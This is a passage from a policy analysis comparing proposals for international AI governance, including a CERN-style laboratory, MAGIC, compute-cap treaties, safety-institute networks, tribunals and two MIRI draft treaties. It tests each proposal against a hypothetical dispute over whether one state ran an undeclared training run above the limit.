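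There would be two tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in less sensitive work. The main bodies would share power as follows:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per state, possibly with a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission | Appoints the executive director, sets membership terms, approves major decisions on scaling and release |
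| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts | Advises on scaling and release, audits compliance with the safety framework |
| Mission Alignment Board | Members who propose their own successors, subject to approval by the Member Representative Board | Audits the laboratory's strategy and publishes part of the results |
| Leadership | An executive director and directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations | Runs the laboratory from day to day |

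*Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes release rules that get stricter as models become more dangerous. The laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to use. It would license riskier models to qualified firms, and keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers, where customers could use them only remotely.

The budget is €30–35 billion for the first three years, of which about €25 billion would go to data centres. Most of the money would come in advance from the EU, national governments and private partners, and the laboratory could later earn more by selling licences and renting out spare computing capacity. Petropoulos and colleagues mention that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so the laboratory would probably start well behind the leading companies. It would also need more money soon after those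 three years, because AI chips last about four years.

The hiring plan is meant to avoid the recruitment problems of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. EU auditors reported for 2023 that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues would use the same legal form, a Joint Undertaking, because EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed. But they would drop its restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements and pay competitive salaries. The executive director could appoint and dismiss the other four directors. Programme directors would have three months to refine and defend their plans, and approved programmes would run for five to seven years.

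### A coalition that grows step by step

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, imagines a coalition of companies and countries that would eventually lead the world in AI. The coalition would first develop highly secure chips and data centres. It would then work on safety and agree on a plan for training more powerful systems. Members would combine their resources to go far beyond human abilities only after completing these steps. Finally, the coalition would distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of its models.

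Members could join gradually. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. The companies would test each other's models for flaws. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, for instance whether to allow a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the sake of the next advance. The coalition's safety experts could then apply that standard in their rulings, although Brundage acknowledges that people would also have to agree on what counts as a rigorous estimate of the risk.

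He leaves the voting rules open but warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow down the joint one while its own catches up. He suggests that people chosen by lot might make some of the decisions, since they would have no interest in delaying the joint project.

### What the laboratory could rule on

A joint laboratory has the most authority over what it owns. It can refuse to release its model, and its own records show how much compute the training took. It can also ration its computing power, much as CERN requires outside scientists to submit a proposal before using its machines.

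Petropoulos and colleagues would let members suspend a state's votes, restrict its access or expel it for serious breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer. CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it did not need inspectors to establish that the invasion had happened. Evidence of a secret technology transfer would be much harder to get, because it would probably be inside the accused state, while the audits in the proposal examine the laboratory.

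The test dispute raises the same difficulty. If State A had used the laboratory's chips, the laboratory's records would show what the chips did in the 30 unexplained days. But A used its own cluster. Ho's AI Safety Project and the European laboratory would both leave A free to train there, so neither would have a rule to apply to the dispute.

Their engineers could still say whether State B's estimate is plausible, because people who train large models know what utilisation real clusters reach. This would help a referee weigh the two accounts, but it would not show what State A's chips did.

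MAGIC does have a suitable rule, because its suggested threshold is the same as the limit in the invented treaty. The rule would allow A's declared run but prohibit a single run as large as B's figure. But Hausenloy and colleagues make the signatories responsible for verifying each other's compliance, so B would be both accuser and verifier. They expect much of the evidence to come from records that cloud providers already keep, but if A's government runs the cluster itself, there is no independent provider to ask.

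Hausenloy and colleagues compare this mutual verification to proposals for an IAEA for AI and accept that it may require physical access to data centres. Inspectors with that access might settle the dispute, but they could do so just as well without the joint laboratory. The laboratory's own staff would have a conflict of interest if they did the job, because they would be inspecting their competitors.

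Brundage expects countries in the coalition to watch outside projects through surveillance and espionage, as they do now. Such intelligence could give B a reason to complain, but not a ruling that A would have to take seriously.

### Would pooling the work make rulings unnecessary?

Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that the dispute would never arise if A and B did their most advanced work together. Scientists from both countries would see the same records, and neither government would have to guess what the other was training. Brundage adds that a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down when it met a safety problem, because smaller projects that cut corners would still be unable to catch up.

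A joint laboratory works only if states bring all their advanced work into it. A member that kept a second project at home could combine its own results with what it learned from the others, so pooling can make cheating more rewarding. As a partial remedy, Brundage proposes dividing the laboratory's knowledge among separate teams to limit what any one member can take away. He admits that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

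Frazier doubts that governments would work together on AI as they did on particle physics. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring countries with similar aims, and their research raised few questions about profit or defence. In AI, South Korea wants to be one of the top three powers by 2027, France is paying for national "champions", and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. Frazier thinks regular expert reports on the state of the science are a more realistic form of cooperation.

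In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage accepts that his coalition could fail in the same way. He hopes for a better result because AI began in private companies rather than the military, and because very few firms can make the equipment needed for advanced chips. The Baruch Plan would have let the authority control or inspect all nuclear fission, so its drafters did not expect pooling to make inspection unnecessary.

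Some supporters of an IAEA for AI call the CERN idea a distraction. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. In their view, a new public laboratory is politically realistic but would trail the leading companies and do little for safety. Merging those companies and pausing development elsewhere might do much more, but the companies are unlikely to agree. These critics would therefore focus on a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of AI development, followed by an agency that checks compliance.

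One answer is that the two kinds of institution are compatible. Chatham House presents a CERN for AI as a complement to regulators, treaties and certification bodies, and Hausenloy and colleagues say that an auditing body could work alongside MAGIC. This does not fully answer the objection, which is about priorities. Ministers have limited time for negotiations, and €30 billion spent on a laboratory cannot also pay for inspectors.

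A better argument for a joint laboratory is that inspectors need research to know what to look for. Petropoulos and colleagues cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. Without better safety research, an agency could count FLOP but might be unable to say whether a model was safe. Brundage also wants joint research on location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers for chips, which would let states verify agreements they cannot verify today. These are good reasons to share research on testing and verification, but that research would not require a joint project to build the world's most powerful AI.

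The laboratory could also give states a reason to accept inspection. Ho and colleagues suggest giving states that take part in a governance regime access to AI technology or computing resources, and MAGIC would share its benefits among signatories. An agency could then threaten to cut off a state that refused its inspectors. The threat depends on the value of what the agency can withhold, so it would be strongest under MAGIC's monopoly and much weaker if the laboratory's models were worse than those on the market.

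The critics are right on the narrower question of who could settle a disputed declaration. A ban on outside training needs inspection whether or not a joint laboratory exists, and without inspectors no one at the laboratory can tell whether its members are keeping their promises.

### Who pays and who can overrule the scientists

CERN's largest contributors have no more votes than its smallest, which Chatham House sees as protection against any single state abusing its position. According to Frazier, members also have no guarantee that CERN will spend their contributions in their own economies, which weakens one motive for interfering in its plans. A large contributor could still threaten to leave, though Petropoulos and colleagues note that members commit to at least seven years of funding.

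The European design would give large contributors more influence by weighting votes partly by investment. If votes exactly matched contributions to CERN in 2022 and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, Germany and the United Kingdom, which together contributed 34.5%, could jointly block any of them. The real effect would be smaller because the weighting is only partial, and the founders would still have to negotiate the exact majority.

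Petropoulos and colleagues defend a board of politicians, arguing that AI is already political and that a neutral appearance would only invite hidden influence. They would limit the board to high-level strategy, because governments that could steer individual programmes would favour their own industries. But they count the release of a powerful model as a strategic decision. The biggest investors would therefore have the most say in one of the laboratory's most important safety rulings, and they might share in the revenue if the release went ahead. The independent experts could advise against a release, and a published audit might reveal that the board had ignored them.

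Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget or voting rules for MAGIC. They suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, which would probably give those states a lot of influence over its funding. Its scientists would sign secrecy agreements and could face prison for breaking them. If a leading sponsor pushed for a stronger model before the safety evidence was ready, a scientist who objected might have no legal way to tell the public.

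Brundage wants much more openness, with whistleblowers protected and leaders removed where necessary after a breach of integrity. He also wants the United States to lead, and suggests that its National Security Agency could test the project's defences. He recognises that this might allow the US security services to capture the project, or make it look as if they had.

The companies that supply models to Ho's AI Safety Project threaten its independence more than governments do. A company that disliked the researchers' last report could refuse to let them examine its next model, and equal votes among member states would not prevent that.

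## Treaty proposals: rulings by a network of institutes or by a tribunal

A governing council is poorly placed to rule on disputes between its own members. Under the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first council would consist of the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would have to agree unanimously even to approve a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another state's request. Other proposals would not leave technical rulings to a council. One would give them to the government institutes that already test AI models, and others would add a tribunal.

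### A compute cap with no judge

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti (a co-author of the MAGIC proposal) and Akash Wasil published a proposed treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would prohibit developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for military or civilian purposes. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit.

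In the test dispute, the run that State A declared (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP) falls between the two limits, so A could allow it under supervision. A single run as large as State B's figure (2.8 × 10²⁴) would be illegal. But no one would have the job of deciding which figure is right. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and would commit only to negotiating in good faith about admitting independent evaluators and creating an agency to verify compliance.

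Until those talks succeed, B could take its suspicion to the UN Security Council, where A or an ally may have a veto. The duty to report to the Council also covers any "individual or group" suspected of building dangerous AI, which fits a rogue company better than a government. B could also invoke Article XII, under which the parties to a dispute consult each other and settle it by negotiation or by other peaceful means "of the parties' choice". A could choose arbitration, but it could also keep negotiating for years.

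The treaty's definitions leave room for dispute. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as single-precision operations, which are calculations on 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models mostly with 16-bit or smaller numbers because this is faster, and B's calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed. A could therefore argue that its cluster performed hardly any FLOP in the treaty's sense. A sensible court would probably reject an argument that makes the cap meaningless, but here the two governments would have to settle it between themselves. If A says that the chips spent the 30 unexplained days on inference, B could point out that the treaty's definition of compute includes running a model. A would reply that the limit applies only to the compute "required to develop" a system.

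Miotti also founded ControlAI, a campaign group, and in 2024 he published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*, with Tolga Bilge and two others. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions strong enough to keep those controls in place when states quarrel, and finally support research into powerful AI that people can control. One reader objected that monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) defines the prohibition by what the AI can do. Such a ban would not depend on a FLOP count, but it would need people who test models to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent or about to become so.

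### How a network of institutes would reach a finding

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies whose staff test advanced models and study their risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a *conditional AI safety treaty*, under which a training run above a compute threshold could continue only if an international network of these institutes found the risk acceptable. Unlike MAGIC, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

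The institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count towards it. Companies that rent out computing power would report how much each customer uses. Once a developer crossed the threshold, an institute or another public body would examine the model at intervals during training, with at least partial access to its internal workings.

Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security and its governance, including its safety culture (how seriously managers and staff take safety). The IAEA already assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees. The institutes could also require the developer to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the evidence shows the risk is below a set level.

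The institutes would then rule, but the proposal's wording leaves the burden of proof unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next sentence, states must ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, so the institutes would have to show the danger. If the tests are inconclusive, as they probably would be in many of the hard cases, only the first sentence suggests a pause.

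The proposal has no voting rule either. The institutes could make a finding that obliges a government to act, but states would be responsible for carrying out a pause, even though the abstract gives the network "authority to pause development".

### If the accused state's institute disagrees

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. A's declared run is below it, so no institute has examined the model, and B complains that A trained above the threshold without an audit. Under jurisdictional certification, A could end an inquiry by calling the cluster military. That would be harder under this treaty, because Scholefield and colleagues want it to cover military models too.

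The institutes could settle some points quickly. They decide how to calculate the threshold, so they can say whether synthetic data counts, although a decision made after B's complaint would look like a rule written for A. Evaluators with full access to A's model could count its parameters and check the figure of 20 billion. They would need the cluster's records to check the number of training tokens, which they could not determine from the finished model, and to account for the other 30 days.

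Those records are in country A. Scholefield and colleagues point out that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because the testers need security clearance. The institutes would therefore have to recognise one another's results. If A's institute reports that the chips were running inference, B's institute must accept the report or break the arrangement. As with certification, A's institute would know the most about the case but also have the strongest reason to protect A.

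The proposal doesn't specify a voting rule, so it is unclear how much a dissent from A's institute would matter. If the network needed unanimity, the dissent would be a veto. If a majority were enough, A could lose to institutes that had seen less of the evidence, and the network's membership would matter a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If A were China, it would face a majority consisting mostly of American allies, and France would count twice, once by itself and once through the EU. China had no official institute when they wrote. Researchers had found five Chinese institutions that together did similar work, so the Chinese government would first have to choose which of them would represent it in the network.

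The network could also exclude the institutes of both A and B and leave the decision to the others. This looks like the fairest rule, but its drawback would be greatest if A and B were the United States and China, because the remaining institutes would be judging very large training runs without help from the countries where most of them take place.

Under any of these rules, only A's government can stop work in A's data centre. A finding against A would be a public accusation backed by experts, and other states could respond by restricting trade. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share in the benefits of AI are the most promising incentives for an agreement, but they do not make either depend on the institutes' findings.

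They also suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. This would help B more than any voting rule, because inspectors who work for neither side could read A's records themselves, though only the records A keeps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the conditional treaty among proposals that depend on tools not yet good enough for regulation, such as meters built into chips.

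### Experts who work for governments

The best argument for the institutes is that they already exist and employ people who can do the work. The British and American institutes, for example, have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an earlier and shorter case for the same treaty, describes the institutes as independent of AI companies because they are public. An institute needs that independence to rule against a company, but in the test dispute the accused is A's government, which employs the staff of A's institute.

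Governments can redirect an institute as well as pressure it. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These cases show that an institute's mandate can change with its government's priorities, though not that either government has altered a test result. A treaty that relies on national institutes would need to protect their budgets and senior staff from such changes, but Scholefield and colleagues propose no way to do this.

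Even honest institutes would face a second difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" of safety. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that the results are hard to interpret. A model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be of little use to a novice. Righetti prefers tests that would persuade almost any policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, even though these are much harder to run.

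The standard of acceptable risk is just as uncertain. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* suggests that developers show a risk of losing control below 0.002% a year, and calls this the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal for reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, or 0.01% a year, which is five times as high. The difference hardly matters for now, because current evaluations cannot measure either level of risk. Two competent institutes could examine the same model and disagree, so a dissent from A's institute would not prove bad faith.

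Set against the five questions, the two treaties have these answers:

| Question | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What are the rulings about? | Compliance, the thresholds and whether to lift the ban, once an agency exists | The threshold and whether a model's risk is acceptable |
| Who makes the final finding? | Not stated; the parties choose how to settle disputes | The institutes, with no voting rule |
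| Who are the staff? | Not stated | Public evaluators and accredited private auditors |
| Who pays? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What protects findings from members? | Protection for whistleblowers, but none for the agency | Not stated |

### What a tribunal would add

With a tribunal, people who work for neither A nor B would make the decision. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) suggests an "adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" alongside a political council, a scientific commission, a joint laboratory and an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance.

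In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce (2025) draws lessons from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. He argues that arms treaties mainly bind governments, whereas the people who break an AI treaty are likely to work for private companies. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since the ICC cannot try a company. He also thinks states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court, but he would borrow some of the ICC's rules.

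One is *complementarity*, the rule that the ICC takes a case only if the state concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. In the test dispute, A's own institute would investigate first, and B could go to the tribunal if it thought the investigation was a sham. Pearce also admires the ICC's rules on cooperation, which oblige member states to help with its cases. The tribunal could use similar rules to get sales records from the country that supplied A's chips. He warns that even a demanding system could be ineffective without cooperation from third parties, because the data centre, the developers and the company that owns them may all be in different places.

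A judge with a long fixed term has less to fear from a government than an employee of a national institute does, but nationality can still matter. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. The two dissenters were the Russian and Chinese judges. The court decides by majority, so their dissent did not block the order, but Russia ignored it.

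Governments can also stop a tribunal from working or stay out of it. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which reviews rulings in trade disputes, and in December 2019 the body no longer had enough members to hear appeals. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the ICC. If a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on consent, the states with the largest clusters can withhold theirs, and the tribunal could then hear disputes only between less important AI powers.

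Speed is a problem even for a tribunal that everyone accepts. The ICJ issued its order on Ukraine as an interim measure, 18 days after Ukraine applied. At the speed B assumes, A's cluster would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (2,048 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 14 days. A tribunal that moved as fast as the ICJ did in an emergency would still be too late to prevent the violation, unless B complained before the run began.

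Full judgments take far longer. Argentina sued Uruguay at the ICJ in 2006 over pulp mills on a shared river, and the court ruled in 2010. Two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, dissented and criticised the court for weighing complex scientific evidence without appointing its own experts. Judges in the test dispute would likewise hear A's and B's engineers disagree about utilisation, and would need their own engineers to tell who was right.

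### Separating judges from inspectors

Placing judges inside the agency could give them that expertise. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes combining ordinary courts with a specialised agency that does its own monitoring and has its own adjudication body. States might be willing to delegate some decisions to the agency because AI systems operate across borders and judging them may take a great deal of technical knowledge.

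But judges inside the agency would be colleagues of the inspectors whose work they assess. An inspector who has accused A has a reputation to defend. The agency also needs A's cooperation for its next visit, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The agency that Miotti and Wasil propose would have a more direct conflict of interest. It would study very powerful AI, verify compliance with the ban, and be able to lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. Its researchers would have a professional interest in whether it reached that conclusion.

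Separate judges might also let inspectors write more frankly. If only a tribunal could find a breach, inspectors could report what they saw without having to avoid a legal term, as the IAEA's secretariat did over Iran in 2003. They would still know the likely consequences of a damning report, so separation would reduce the pressure on them but not remove it.

Separation is less useful when the rule needs little interpretation, as when a single training run is far above the limit. Judges could still let state A challenge the measurements before other states cut off its chip supply, and that protection is worth some delay when the penalty is severe.

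In the test dispute, the engineers would establish what the chips did during the 30 days and how many operations each run used. The judges would decide whether 16-bit operations count, whether generating synthetic data counts, and who loses if A's records are missing. The outcome could well depend on missing records, so the drafters would do better to settle the rule on them in the treaty than to leave it to the first tribunal that needs it.

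The difference in speed also suggests combining the two. Inspectors or institutes could order a short pause on preliminary evidence, and the pause would lapse unless the tribunal confirmed it. A mistaken order would cost A fairly little. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, leaving 2,048 chips idle for 30 days would cost about $4.4 million. But if the institutes wrongly let the run continue, A could finish the model and copy it before the judges met.

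## Treaty texts: majority rule and great-power veto in two drafts

Two draft treaties set nearly the same limits on AI development but differ in who would settle disputes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a council of 15 states, which would make most decisions by majority vote. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published a redraft. It gives the daily work to a Coalition Technical Body, overseen by a council of the United States and China, each with a veto. Below, *agency draft* refers to the first text and *coalition draft* to the second.

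Both drafts have 15 articles in the same order, and many paragraphs match almost word for word. One comment in the coalition draft mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency", which that draft does not create. The drafts are unusually easy to compare because they set nearly the same limits but have different people apply them.

Neither text is ready to sign. The agency draft says its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Both drafts leave many details to unwritten annexes, and Scher and colleagues call their numerical thresholds guesses.

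### Limits that both drafts share

The run State A declared in the test dispute (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP) needs approval under both drafts, because it falls between the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. State A would have had to report the run before it began, include the training code and a compute estimate, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, the further training of an existing model. Any further training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training. If A had started from such a model, its declared figure would be seven times the limit, and State B would not need to prove anything about the 30 unexplained days.

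The definitions settle several points A's lawyers could dispute. Both drafts count FLOP as operations on 16-bit numbers, or in the format the developer used if that gives a higher total, so A could not lower its total by choosing a convenient format. A training run means a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which appears to exclude inference and the generation of synthetic data. If A had trained three more models of the declared size, it would have needed approval for each.

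A definition in Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Article XII allows other states to respond to such attempts with military force as a last resort, so a wrong estimate of utilisation could help justify an air strike.

Article V also requires any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at 50% utilisation and with fast 8-bit calculations. They accept that finding such small clusters will be hard.

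A's cluster of 2,048 H100-equivalents is 128 times this limit. If A never declared the facility, inspectors could establish a violation by counting chips, whatever the chips had computed. If A did declare it, the agency should already have had inspectors, cameras or power meters there during the 30 days. The test dispute would be difficult to settle if A had declared the facility but the monitoring was too weak to show what happened.

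The agency draft gives governments 120 days to find their clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. They must update the register at least every 90 days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

### What the technical staff could decide alone

Article IV lets the staff refuse a training run if the developer has not given them enough access to its data. They do not have to show that the run is dangerous or over the limit. If they approve a run and later see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", they can order a pause until they think it is safe to continue, and the order can cover a class of runs. Neither draft defines "worrisome" or limits the length of a pause.

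Article VII gives the staff a stronger power. If they conclude that their methods cannot provide enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved devices then check that the chips stay off. The coalition draft keeps this rule from the agency draft almost unchanged, except for the name of the body that makes the assessment.

The power to shut down chips shifts the burden of proof to A, much as the IAEA's Board did with Iran in June 2025. But under Article VII, a lack of evidence has an immediate consequence, and nobody has to find A in breach first. The power covers only what the chips are doing now, so the staff could shut down A's cluster without ever establishing what it did during the 30 days.

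The staff could also restrict how chips operate to make the question less likely to arise. According to Scher and colleagues, chips need much faster connections for training than for inference with the training methods of 2025. The staff could therefore require slow cables in any facility declared to be for inference only. If they had done so when A's declared run ended, A would have struggled to train another large model on the same cluster. Both drafts also allow limits on the chips' speed and numerical precision, and reruns of declared work to check that it gives the declared result.

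The director-general has a separate emergency power to immediately change the compute thresholds, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of prohibited research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. For instance, lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP could stop new runs as large as the one A declared. Neither draft forbids reissuing the same change after it lapses, although the council can dismiss a director-general who abuses the power.

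The drafts differ in how far the staff could act alone. The agency draft gives most of these powers to "the ISIA", which includes the council as well as the Technical Secretariat. Refusals, pauses and shutdowns are not on the list of decisions that need the council's approval, so the natural reading is that the secretariat could make them. The coalition draft gives the powers to the technical body by name, but each council member can veto its decisions. The United States or China could therefore cancel a pause or shutdown within its own borders. The draft sets no deadline for a veto and does not require the member to give reasons.

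### What the council decides

In both drafts, the council decides whether to send a challenge inspection, whether a state has broken the treaty, and what to do about a breach. If it finds a breach, it may require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It may also recommend *protective actions*, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. The council can ask the technical staff to collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution, but the council itself decides whether there was a breach.

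Neither draft requires the staff to make a separate finding of fact before the council votes. The agency draft comes closer. Under Article IV, if the ISIA determines that a declared run violates the treaty, it must give every party enough information to judge for itself. The draft does not explain how this determination relates to the council's own finding under Article XI. Still, the secretariat could use Article IV to show all members the evidence even if a majority of the council preferred to do nothing.

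The main differences between the drafts are these:

| Subject and article | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: agency draft | Scher and colleagues: coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members (III) | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions (III) | Majority for most decisions; two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the director-general | Consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions |
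| Money (III) | Assessed contributions from all parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Assessed contributions from council members, on a scale they set |
| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP (IV) | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as consent, unless it extends the period | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Exemptions from the training limits (IV) | Two-thirds of the council, for activities the director-general considers safe | The technical body, subject to veto |
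| Information about declared runs (IV, X) | Confidential unless the agency determines that there is a violation | Full sharing with the United States and China |
| Shutdown of chips that staff cannot verify (VII) | The agency orders it | The technical body orders it, subject to veto; the council may also have remote switches |
| Interviews with researchers and auditors inside companies (IX) | Agency staff | Personnel from the United States and China |
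| Start of a challenge inspection (X) | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Finding of breach and remedies (XI) | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amendments (XIV) | Acceptance by all parties, or no objection within 90 days if the council recommends the change | Consensus of the council |

The agency draft also has a conference of all parties, which meets at least once a year, elects ten of the council's members and adopts the budget. The coalition draft has no such body. Other states can attend a review conference every three years, and the council can invite some of them to join its discussions, but they can't vote. The United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone, because an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it.

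Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that no agreement can work without the two countries, which do most of the world's frontier AI development, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect that other powerful states might join the council later. In its 2026 summary, however, MIRI describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

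### Who signs, who sees the evidence and who pays

Counting 30 days of silence as consent protects developers from a slow agency, but only weakly, because the ISIA can extend the period any number of times by giving notice. A government can appeal the delay to the director-general or the council, but its developer cannot start while it waits.

The coalition draft removes this protection. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be on site and give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP can begin. They also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes, and the draft provides no appeal. The requirement covers every party, so a laboratory in France would also need both approvals.

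The written approval requirement lets each superpower block the other's declared work. China could stop an American training run that everyone else considered harmless, perhaps because it would help an American company. The technical body can exempt activities such as medical AI and self-driving vehicles, but a council member can veto those exemptions too.

The rules on information follow the same pattern. Under the agency draft, the ISIA keeps the details of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the coalition draft, the technical body gives the United States and China everything relevant to compliance that it receives or produces, and may not filter it. Each of them could therefore check whether the staff had drawn the right conclusion. But other states and their companies would have to trust both superpowers with information about their training methods.

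Full sharing also conflicts with the coalition draft's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities. Article X allows the technical body to disclose them only when strictly necessary, but it also forbids the body to withhold compliance information from the two powers. If an engineer in China reported an illegal cluster there, her name could be relevant to compliance because it would help an analyst judge how much she knew. The draft does not specify which rule would prevail. She could report anonymously, but the staff would then find it harder to test her account.

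In both drafts, the director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and answers to the council. Under the agency draft, ten of the 15 members must agree to appoint or dismiss the director-general. The coalition draft requires the United States and China to agree on both decisions. Neither power could dismiss a director-general alone, which gives some protection to one who offends only one of them. But either could refuse a second term, so a director-general who wanted one would have reason to avoid a serious dispute with either.

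Neither draft gives the staff below the director-general much protection. In both, Article III lacks an equivalent of the IAEA's ban on outside instructions and does not cover how the agency would recruit or pay people who can read a training cluster's records. The division that decides what AI research to prohibit includes a representative from every party. The coalition draft goes further by using American and Chinese personnel, who would work for the governments with the most at stake, to interview researchers and serve as auditors inside companies.

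The agency draft spreads the budget across all parties, and the council sets minimum and maximum contributions. Members could pay extra for safety research. The coalition draft relies on the two council members alone, and either could block the budget because both must agree to it. Neither version of Article III has a penalty for late payment like the IAEA's. Under the coalition draft, if one of the two governments stopped paying during a dispute, the technical body could lose a large part of its income.

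### The test dispute by the clock

Both drafts set the same timetable in Article XI. State B tells state A about its concern and sends a copy to the director-general and the council. State A has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a reply, and halved the time because AI develops so quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

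Suppose A replies on the fifth day that its chips were running inference. B does not believe this and asks the council for a challenge inspection. If the council agrees, A must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The shortest time from complaint to access is then six days plus however long the council takes to decide, for which neither draft sets a deadline. At the speed that B assumes, A's cluster would reach the limit for a single run in about 14 days, so it would get more than 40% of the way there in six. Even if the council decided at once, B would have to complain by the eighth day of an illegal run for inspectors to arrive before the run reached the limit.

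B might be able to go faster by requesting an inspection directly under Article X, which does not require it to wait for A's explanation. That would cut the fixed part of the timetable to 24 hours. But the council would have to decide with only B's evidence, which could make cautious members less willing to vote for an inspection.

The 24 hours would probably be enough to catch A if it had hidden the cluster, because it is difficult to remove 2,048 chips from a building unnoticed when other states are watching the exits. Records are much easier to destroy, since an operator can delete files in minutes. If the cluster is in a declared facility and the dispute is about the 30 days, inspectors could arrive on time and still find nothing useful, so they would depend on data the agency had collected earlier.

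A could also delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors. Both A and B must approve them, and the agency keeps lists of acceptable people for this purpose. If A rejected everyone on the lists, it is unclear whether the 24-hour deadline would still apply. The drafts limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country unless the council changes the number.

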